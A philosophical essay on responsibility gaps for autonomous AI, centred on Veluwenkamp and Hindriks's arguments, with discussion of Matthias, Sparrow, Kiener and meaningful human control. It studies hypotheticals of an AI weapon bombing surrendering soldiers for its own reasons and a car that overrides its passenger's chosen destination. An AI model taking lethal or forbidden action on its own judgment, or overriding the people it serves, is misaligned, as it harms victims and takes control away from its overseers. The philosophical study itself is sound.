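# Herman Veluwenkamp on responsibility gaps created by autonomous AI systems

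## What is a responsibility gap, and why did Matthias and Sparrow think that machines create one?

A responsibility gap is a case in which blame for a harm is fitting but there is no human to blame. Philosophers use the term mostly for harms caused by autonomous machines, and sometimes for the wrongs of corporations and states. For example, a rural clinic with no pathologist relies on a program to look for cancer cells in biopsy images. The program reports lung cancer in a healthy patient, who spends months in fear and pays for treatment before learning that the diagnosis was false. It seems that someone ought to answer for this, but the clinic's staff could not check the result, the programmers did careful work, and it makes little sense to resent software.

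Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name, and Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raised it for weapons. Both thought that such gaps are real. Herman Veluwenkamp, a philosopher at Groningen, denies it and holds that the serious problem is a lack of proper control over what machines do. The University of Groningen's page *dr. H.M. Veluwenkamp* gives responsibility and control gaps, meaningful human control and conceptual engineering (the deliberate revision of concepts) as fields of expertise. Four papers carry most of the view, two of them written with Frank Hindriks, also at Groningen:

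- Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, asks which kind of reasons a system must respond to if some person is to be responsible for what it does.
- Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the harms in question are either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers and regulators.
- Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the very concept of a responsibility gap incoherent.
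- Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes two narrower concepts in its place, one for the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and one for misaligned control.

### What blame requires

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list three conditions for blame that nearly all philosophers accept in some form. The person must be a moral agent, someone who can recognise moral reasons and act on them. They must have had causal control, meaning that they performed the action or caused the outcome. And they must have known, or at least should have known, that the action was wrong or would have unacceptable consequences.

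When something bad happens, no one may be to blame, because the person who caused it has a justification, an excuse or an exemption. Someone has a justification for breaking a promise to help a friend move house if their own mother needs urgent care. Caring for her is a weightier obligation that overrides the promise, so breaking it is not wrong. A bus passenger who knocks someone over during a sudden dizzy spell has an excuse. Coercion can also excuse a person, as can ignorance that is not their own fault. A two-year-old who bites another child has an exemption, because they are not yet a moral agent.

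Exemption is the important one for machines. A minimal agent, in Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, has states such as beliefs, desires or intentions and can reason, decide and act on its own, but cannot respond to moral reasons. For most of their discussion, they assume that autonomous machines are agents of this kind, as do many other writers. The people involved with a machine are either operators or enablers. An operator contributes directly to what the system decides or does, as the pilot of a remote-controlled drone does. An enabler, such as a designer, engineer, manufacturer or regulator, contributes indirectly by making the system's action possible. A fully autonomous machine has enablers but no operators, so the person one would normally consider blaming first is missing.

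### Matthias: how makers and users lose control

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control, as he understands it, involves knowing the particular facts, being able to decide freely and having suitable alternatives to choose from. This principle is easy to apply to ordinary machines. The operating manual sets out what a device will do, and whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for the results as long as it works as described. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, where the shared understanding of how candles burn serves as the manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

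Matthias then examines how much control each artificial intelligence technique leaves to the programmer. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every statement, so any error is the programmer's own. An expert system, which derives conclusions from a store of explicit rules, may apply them in an order the programmer does not know, but the programmer can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numerical weights. Matthias thought that nobody could read these directly, and that one could only present test patterns and observe the output. A reinforcement learning system continues to learn by trial and error after installation, so it makes errors while in use, and the designer cannot remove them all without stopping the system from adapting.

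Suppose, for example, that a lift's learning control system leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the firm a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run. But that does not help determine who is responsible for this particular delay, which the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent.

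The machine's user is in no better position. Sometimes the machine has information that the user lacks. Sometimes it works too fast for a human to supervise in real time, as with a program that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building.

The lung-cancer program is also one of Matthias's examples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. A false alarm can do the patient financial, practical and emotional harm, though it is not fatal. No pathologist confirms the diagnoses and takes responsibility for them, because the program is meant for places without one. Where there is a pathologist, Matthias says, nobody needs the program. This example is slightly awkward for his argument, which the lift fits better. The programmers foresaw the false alarms and chose them over something worse, so they seem blameless more because their choice was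 justified than because they had lost control. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a note, where he remarks that society decides to use a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

Matthias's argument also depends on an assumption he leaves almost unstated, that a lift controller or a diagnosis program is not a moral agent. If the machine could answer for its own behaviour, the blame could go to the machine. Matthias declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence because he thinks the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Few people would dispute his assumption for the systems he had in mind.

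It is less clear that blame is fitting in these cases. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance. He thinks the lift is different because cases like it are becoming more common as people hand more tasks to learning machines, and this threatens both the consistency of morality and the basis of liability law. That is a good reason to worry about these cases, but not a reason to think that anyone deserves blame in them.

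### Sparrow: a war crime without a criminal

Sparrow's example is much harder to dismiss as an accident. An uncrewed aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There was no targeting error or confusion about orders, and the system had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI system directed the aircraft.

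Sparrow's argument concerns future systems that learn from experience and form something like beliefs and values of their own. He thinks cruise missiles and other weapons that merely find their own way to a target raise no new question. Much of his argument depends on a strong claim about autonomy, that if an action originates in an agent and reflects that agent's own ends, nobody else can be responsible for it.

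The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns will make choices that even careful programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

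Sparrow argues that the commanding officer should not be held responsible either. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. Sparrow grants that the same would hold for autonomous weapons if they were merely unpredictable. But they also choose their own targets, so the officer's orders influence the attack without determining it. Punishing the officer would therefore mean punishing someone for a decision they did not control.

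Sparrow thinks a machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that it can be punished only if it can suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and people would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and there would be no moral gain in sending them to die instead of human soldiers. Until then, he thinks, they are like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to bear full responsibility.

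This argument would establish a responsibility gap, but it would not show that anyone should give up the weapons. To support that conclusion, Sparrow adds a premise from just war theory. He counts among the rules of *jus in bello*, which govern conduct within a war, the requirement that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths of enemies, and above all of civilians. He thinks that killing people without meeting this requirement treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who made the decision and why. The requirement also has a practical basis, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that wars will always include some deaths for which no one is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically produce such deaths. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

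Sparrow says that having a human approve each strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects armies to abandon the practice. This is because air combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, and the communication link to a human supervisor is an obvious target for an enemy.

### The reply from Simpson and Müller

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2015) agree in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that an agent can be autonomous enough to relieve its minders of responsibility but not enough to bear it in full itself. Their example is the killing of the British toddler James Bulger, whom two ten-year-old boys abducted in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen what their sons did, Simpson and Müller say, then no one is fully responsible for the death.

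They argue that child soldiers are different, because someone armed them and sent them out. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the killings those children carried out. This responsibility does not depend on how wicked Kony's aims were. Driving is an acceptable activity, but it is negligent to give a learner the car keys and let them drive off alone, even if the learner is almost competent. It is likewise negligent to send out an almost autonomous weapon.

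This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon's autonomy is enough to clear the commander of blame. It has less force where nobody was negligent, as when the engineers tested the weapon thoroughly and the officer used it as instructed, but it still killed a civilian. For such cases, Simpson and Müller appeal to a system's tolerance level, which is the reliability it ought to have given its cost, its value and the distribution of the risk. If a bridge collapses under conditions it ought to withstand, an engineer, an inspector or a user is to blame, but perhaps nobody is if it collapses after rainfall expected once in three hundred years, because a stronger bridge would have been a waste of resources. Similarly, it could be permissible to use robots that attack, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and no one would be to blame for those deaths. Simpson and Müller require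 that the robots put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows.

Simpson and Müller call this a "blameworthiness gap", which is somewhat misleading because, on their account, everyone did what morality required and blame is not fitting. In a responsibility gap, blame is fitting but there is no one who can fittingly be blamed. Together the two arguments cover most cases, since either someone fell short of the required standard and is to blame, or no one did and blame is not fitting. But this view requires rejecting Sparrow's premise about just war. Simpson and Müller hold that the crucial question is whether the redistribution of risk is fair, not whether someone is responsible for every death, and anyone who shares Sparrow's view of what soldiers owe their enemies may not accept this.

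### Two conclusions and four kinds of gap

Matthias and Sparrow draw very different practical lessons from a similar diagnosis. "We cannot do without such systems", Matthias writes, because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that people can verify. He concludes that law and moral practice must find some way to deal with the gap, but he does not say how. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because doing so is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame. Much of the difference comes from Sparrow's just-war premise, which has no counterpart in Matthias's argument. Nothing Matthias says implies that a clinic should go without automated diagnoses because no one will be responsible for some of the errors.

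Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless call both Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists", meaning people who treat the gap as new and intractable. They argue that "responsibility" covers several things, and that artificial intelligence can create a gap in each. Matthias and Sparrow discuss the gap in culpability, where nobody can legitimately be blamed for, say, a crash of an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that large organisations produced gaps of this kind long before learning machines existed.

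The other three do not concern blame. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to others, and a doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient. Public accountability is the corresponding duty of public agencies to citizens. It is weakened when a government bases decisions on a private company's software, which outsiders can hardly examine. Active responsibility is the duty to promote shared goals and values, including the prevention of harm. A gap arises here when engineers or managers look only at a system's technical benefits and do not see this duty as theirs.

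When Veluwenkamp denies that responsibility gaps exist, he is talking about blame, and so only about culpability. Even if he is right, the doctor still cannot tell the patient why the program found cancer.

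## Do responsibility gaps exist?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a responsibility gap exists if and only if an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting and no human being can be blamed for it. The definition refers to humans because they count corporations and states, as well as machines, as artificial agents. People can close the gap by blaming a corporation itself if it is a moral agent, but they can't close it by blaming a machine that is only a minimal agent.

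Hindriks and Veluwenkamp give two arguments against responsibility gaps, both from their 2023 paper. The first is that each supposed gap turns out to be either a blameless harm or somebody's indirect fault. The second, which is more ambitious but weaker, is that gaps are impossible because the two halves of the definition of a gap contradict each other. They put this second argument more informally in 2023 and set it out step by step in 2024.

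### The incoherence argument

In the 2024 paper, the argument runs as follows:

1. An artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

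Steps 1 and 2 define a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat step 3 as part of what they mean by "fitting". Step 4 rests on a principle they take from Bart Streumer, "reason implies can", which means that there is a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. For example, nobody has a reason to travel back in time and prevent a crash, however good that would be.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Step 5 is that it is possible to blame someone, and step 2 rules out only humans. If the artificial agent is itself a moral agent, people can blame it, and steps 1 and 2 are both true. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe this situation when they say that the gaps corporations create can be closed. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the artificial agent cannot be blamed either. Most writers accept this for machines, although *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* challenges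 it.

The phrase "can be blamed" is ambiguous. In the plainest sense, people can blame anyone they like, so a court could blame the officer in Sparrow's example, and step 2 is never true. People who believe in gaps mean instead that no human can *justifiably* be blamed. But "reason implies can" is a principle about what is possible. If step 4 is also about what is possible, it is plausible but does not conflict with step 2. Step 4 conflicts with step 2 only if it is about what is justified, and the principle does not support that claim.

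Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could repair the argument by describing the action more fully, as blaming someone *who deserves it*. If nobody deserves blame, this is impossible, just as it is impossible to return a wallet to an owner who does not exist. The principle then implies that there is no reason to do it, so by step 3 blame is not fitting. The repair seems to work, but the argument then shows only that blame is not fitting where nobody deserves it.

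Someone who thinks of the machine as a minimal agent can readily accept that conclusion. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make this point against David Copp, who discusses cases in which every member of an organisation has an excuse or a justification, yet it seems that someone must be to blame. Copp infers that the organisation is a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that if it is a minimal agent, it is exempt, and the natural conclusion is that blame is not fitting. Matthias could say the same about his lift. He could give up the claim that blame is fitting, keep everything he says about the loss of control, and still think that something important is missing when no one is responsible.

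### Definitions that avoid the contradiction

Other philosophers define responsibility gaps without saying that blame is fitting. Johannes Himmelreich says there is a gap if a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. These conditions are consistent, and the bombing in Sparrow's example meets all of them if he is right about the programmers and the officer.

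A responsibility gap, as Himmelreich defines it, need not be a problem. Suppose a two-year-old bites another child at a well-run nursery. The toddler is exempt from responsibility and the staff did nothing wrong, but an adult who bit someone would be responsible. This case fits Himmelreich's definition, yet hardly anyone would think it shows a defect in morality.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can attribute to anyone and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. This definition is also consistent, because a theory and an intuition can disagree when either is mistaken. Da Silva does not count natural disasters as responsibility gaps. The owner of a house destroyed by a storm may look for someone to hold responsible, but everyone in the debate agrees that this would be unreasonable if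 people had made all reasonable efforts to limit the damage.

Da Silva adds that the intuitions should plausibly be justified as well as robust. If a justified intuition must be correct, then blame is fitting although no one deserves it, and the incoherence argument applies again. If the intuition only has to be widespread and persistent, gaps may well exist, but they may be only a common mistake.

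*Instrumental Robots* describes a version that is more useful to Sparrow, in which no one seems to be responsible, although it seems that there *ought to be* someone who is. Just as "There ought to be a lifeguard here" can be true of a beach without one, it can be true that there ought to be someone responsible for every death in war even when nobody is. Sparrow's premise about just war is a requirement of this sort, so the incoherence argument does not refute his case against autonomous weapons. To answer him, one has to argue that the requirement is wrong or that someone does meet it.

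### One crash in three versions

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in gaps that are not there. They think people overlook two facts about blame. The *no-blame point* is that an action can be bad, or even wrong, without anyone being to blame for it. The *indirect-blame point* is that someone may be to blame for a harm because of an earlier fault, even if no one is directly to blame.

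A drunk driver is the standard example of indirect blame. By the time he hits someone, alcohol has impaired his ability to notice reasons and act on them in time. But he could have prevented the accident while still sober, for instance by leaving his keys at home, so he is to blame for it. A person can also be to blame for harm that someone else does. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if someone sabotages another person's car, the saboteur may well be to blame for the crash.

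Now suppose that a self-driving car with no human driver kills a pedestrian.

The accident may have been unavoidable because the pedestrian stepped out from behind a van, too close for any car to stop. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes. The sober driver was neither negligent nor reckless, so she is not to blame, however terrible the result. Nobody is to blame for the self-driving car's accident either, and blame is not fitting.

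The engineers were negligent because they knew that the cameras worked badly in low sunlight and released the car without fixing them. The car is a minimal agent, so no one is directly to blame, but the engineers are indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks remark that such people are easy to overlook because they are usually far from the accident. The same reasoning addresses a common worry that companies will use autonomous machines to escape blame, since anyone who sets up a machine to do harm for that purpose is to blame for setting it up.

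This version is less tidy when the negligence was slight and the harm enormous. Da Silva cites a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. There is some blame here, but it may seem far too little. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a note that one could define gaps by degree, and they criticise philosophers who infer how much blame is appropriate from the mere fact that something bad happened. On their view, the number of deaths does not by itself show that any blame is missing, which many people will find hard to accept.

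The engineers took every reasonable care with the self-driving car. They tested it thoroughly, the regulator approved it, and it had an excellent record. But it had learned to treat a certain pattern of reflected light as a road sign, and it drove into a woman in a reflective coat. It had plenty of time to stop, and almost any human driver would have.

This is the case Matthias had in mind. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not discuss it in the 2024 paper, since the engineers in their car example are negligent, but their account implies an answer. If the risk the car posed was morally acceptable, the death was a blameless accident. If the risk was too high, the people who made and approved the car failed in their duty to make it safe enough and are indirectly to blame.

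The second half of this answer is too strong, because a machine can pose an unacceptable risk without anyone being to blame for it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if a machine is too dangerous, its enablers "must have failed" in their duty. But suppose that the fault was in every car of that model and would eventually have killed hundreds of people, and that no reasonable test would have revealed it. The car was far too dangerous, yet the engineers neither knew this nor should have known it, so they have an excuse under Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own conditions for blame. That is a reason to drop the word "must", but it does not show that there is a responsibility gap, because non-culpable ignorance makes the harm blameless.

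The engineers could not foresee this particular mistake, but they knew that a learning system would make some mistakes that nobody had predicted. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, therefore traces responsibility to the people who chose to delegate the task to the system, and holds that they are blameworthy if the risk was not justified. This makes the careful engineers look more like people who took a calculated risk than people who lost control, and they have a justification if the risk was worth taking.

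Matthias's remaining argument is that this death differs from one caused by bad luck, because the car could have stopped and "chose" not to.

### Is a human driver the right comparison?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this idea depends on comparing the machine with a human adult, which they call the "anthropomorphic mistake". Sparrow makes the comparison when he brings up the war-crimes charge that a human pilot would face. Christian List similarly worries that the humans involved with an AI system may bear less responsibility than a person would have borne for the same act. Both seem to assume that if a human would be blameworthy to some degree for an act, someone must be equally blameworthy when a machine does it. Himmelreich builds the comparison into his definition of a responsibility gap.

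But a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and when a young child does harm, there may be no one to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that the right comparison supports the opposite view.

This is a little unfair to Sparrow, who himself compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. It also shows less than Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest. The comparison with children explains why the machine is not to blame, which Sparrow already accepts, but it does not clear the adults. Unlike autonomous cars, toddlers are not designed to drive, and anyone who put a toddler in charge of a car would be to blame for what followed. Whether the engineers are to blame depends on how careful they were and whether the risk was worth taking, and neither comparison settles that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have usefully removed one reason for thinking that blame is fitting,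 but they still need the no-blame point to show that it is not.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a version of his example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. In the story, a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. About half the participants were told that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible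 the pilot and the general were.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table gives the size of these differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A value of about 0.5 is considered medium and 0.8 large.

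| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | General more responsible with AI pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Even so, the AI's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and in Japan it did not differ significantly from the midpoint. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions in any country. People seem to have moved some responsibility from the pilot to the general and left the total about the same.

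Kneer and Christen take this as support for John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm although no one is a fit subject for it. But they asked about moral responsibility, not whether anyone should be punished. They cite a study by Feier and colleagues, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to a person. That suggests that ratings of responsibility do not reliably predict how much people will punish.

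The experiment is good evidence that people still look for someone to hold responsible when a machine does something terrible. If a gap is a mismatch between theory and robust intuitions, as Da Silva says, this supports the half of the claim about intuitions, at least for one wartime story and three rich countries. But it is weak evidence that blame is fitting, because the participants were also quite willing to hold the AI itself responsible, which philosophers on both sides mostly regard as a mistake. If the participants were wrong about the machine, they may also be wrong about the general.

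Other evidence also suggests that people blame those who could not have done better. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes an experiment in which participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Kraaijeveld (2020) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution cannot justify retribution when there is no eligible target, and that people should take responsibility for controlling that desire. The experiments cannot refute this argument because they measure the desire, not whether it is justified.

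### What the victims are left with

Even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right and nobody is to blame for the death of the woman in the reflective coat, her husband may still be worse off than if a human had been driving. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (Rebera 2024) argues for this view. Reactive attitudes are responses, such as resentment and gratitude, to how others treat us. Victims make sense of a harm partly by adjusting these attitudes as they learn more. If a human had been driving, the husband might stay angry on learning that the driver was drunk, but not if the driver was blinded by the sun. An AI system can disrupt this process because it is unclear whether such attitudes apply to it at all. The victim may then suffer a further harm, which Rebera calls "hermeneutic", meaning that it concerns the ability to understand what has happened.

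Rebera says that this harm can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden risks*, add that the harm does not require flawed design, biased data or misuse. The objection shows that, even if Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right about blame, calling a harm blameless does not resolve everything that troubled people about it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's 2024 paper does not discuss this point.

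Tollon's *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) predates this objection but comes closest to answering it. It argues that it is appropriate to take an "objective attitude" to AI systems, treating them as things to manage rather than resent. If people routinely did this, they might understand a fatal software error much as they understand a brake failure. But this would help only those who managed to take that attitude, and it would not remove a difficulty that Vallor and Vierkant (2024) raise in *Find the Gap*. A machine is not vulnerable to its victims' moral emotions, whereas a human driver who meets the husband can be moved by his grief.

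In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) offers victims something more definite. He thinks that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault.

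Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason someone fails to act on persists as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had reason to keep the child safe, and now that he cannot, he has reason to answer to the parents.

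Many people can be in the driver's position after an accident with an AI system. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, has written software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and consultants who contributed. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. Someone whose faulty backup system never came into operation is not answerable, because it did not cause anything.

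Kiener admits that this creates a problem, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people might solve it by volunteering to take responsibility. If a suitable person does so, the victims can hold them answerable without injustice to that person.

Kiener's view conflicts less with Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's than it first appears to, because they deny that any blame is missing and he does not claim that anyone deserves more of it. All three can agree that the careful engineers are not blameworthy. Kiener adds that the husband may still demand an explanation from them. An explanation may relieve some of the harm that Rebera describes, though a sincere "we did our best" from forty engineers could also leave the husband as bewildered as before.

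Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will object that there is still no one to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if responsibility is both absent and needed. Once victims can get answers from the people involved, he sees no further need for blame, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. A retributivist, who thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, will say that answers are no substitute for punishment, but in the case of the careful engineers there is no wrongdoer to punish.

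## Who can be held responsible if responsibility depends on responding to reasons?

Matthias based his case for responsibility gaps on the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Whether the makers and users of a learning machine have lost control depends on what control is. Many philosophers understand it as reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them. On this view, an addict may lack control over her own actions, and a general may control a distant attack.

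### Fischer and Ravizza on control

The version of this idea that most influenced the debate about machines comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They look at the process, or "mechanism", that leads to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. As Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises their test for responsibility, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on reasons in at least some.

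A drug addict has good reasons to stop taking drugs and go to work. But if her craving is irresistible, she would take the drug in almost any circumstances, however strong the reasons against it. She is not responsive enough to reasons to have the control that blame requires. Someone who takes the same drug at a party out of curiosity, but would have refused if they had to drive home, is responsive enough.

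The test sets a lower bar for acting on reasons than for recognizing them, so it does not excuse ordinary weakness of will. Suppose a man finds a wallet, sees that he ought to return it and keeps it anyway. He is still in control if the same way of deciding would have led him to return it in some other situation, such as with the owner's child standing beside him. He does not need to be able to bring that situation about, because imagining it is only a way to find out how his actual decision-making works.

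Fischer and Ravizza add that the mechanism must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. The coin does not respond to reasons, but the person knowingly relied on it and cannot shift the blame to it.

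### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use this theory to define "meaningful human control", a phrase that had become popular in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had explained in detail what it meant. They treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. Fischer and Ravizza's theory suits this approach because it does not require any power that only human minds have. Handing a decision to a machine therefore does not by itself end human responsibility. In their view, however, meaningful human control requires more than the presence of a person who can intervene, since that person may merely press a button whenever a light goes on.

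The *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon, too, may never have hit a child only because no child was ever near a target. To track the reason against killing children, it would have to not fire if children were there.

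Designers can also meet this condition by changing the surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane to itself.

The *tracing condition* adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. As when a drunk driver is indirectly to blame, responsibility traces back to an earlier point, but here it can trace back to a different person. A pilot ought to check before a flight that the collision-avoidance system will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this. If they did their part badly, responsibility traces back to them.

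This condition can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No single person has both kinds of understanding, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would look for an earlier fault, such as a failure to train the commanders properly, and would call the harm blameless if there was none.

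### Facts or motives?

The word "reasons" in the tracking condition is ambiguous, and Veluwenkamp spends the first half of his 2022 paper trying to settle what it should mean. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the belief and desire on which a person acts. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. This is her motivating reason, but if it doesn't rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Conversely, she could know that it will rain but fail to see that this is a reason to take one.

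Writers on meaningful human control had mostly described tracking in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, for example, arrange a driver's reasons for steering right on a scale from "proximal", such as the intention to leave the motorway, to "distal", such as the aim of going to bed early and doing well at work. Veluwenkamp finds the scale useful but points out that people can be mistaken at every level. A driver might intend to take the next exit because she believes it leads home, when a flood has closed the road beyond it. Her car would take the exit if it tracked her intention, but drive on if it tracked her normative reasons.

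Veluwenkamp argues for the second car by returning to the example of the addict. She acts on a motivating reason, since she wants a high and believes that the drug will give her one, but she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory must therefore concern normative reasons. Veluwenkamp concludes that if meaningful human control owes its plausibility to theories of this kind, it must concern normative reasons too.

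The step from the addict to the car is doubtful, because Fischer and Ravizza's test applies to the whole process that leads to an action, and the car is only part of it. An ordinary car goes wherever the driver steers it, whether or not she has good reason to go there, and nobody thinks this deprives her of control. The argument is more convincing when she has handed the decision over to the car, because then only the car can respond to the flood.

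Another difficulty comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's case of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that she is clearly culpable and that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to her bad reasons. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon fails the condition because it does not respond to the strong normative reasons against the attack. If tracking were necessary for the kind of control that makes someone responsible, the commander would escape blame, which is absurd. So anyone who accepts Veluwenkamp's reading has to deny that responsibility requires tracking.

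It is also unclear in what sense humans are still in control if a system follows facts that its users reject. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons count against going, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. By contrast, it seems quite sensible for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed. Veluwenkamp could reply that an adult's decision about where to go is itself a fact that counts in favour of taking him there. A car that tracked normative reasons would then usually obey its passenger, though the harm to the child makes this case hard.

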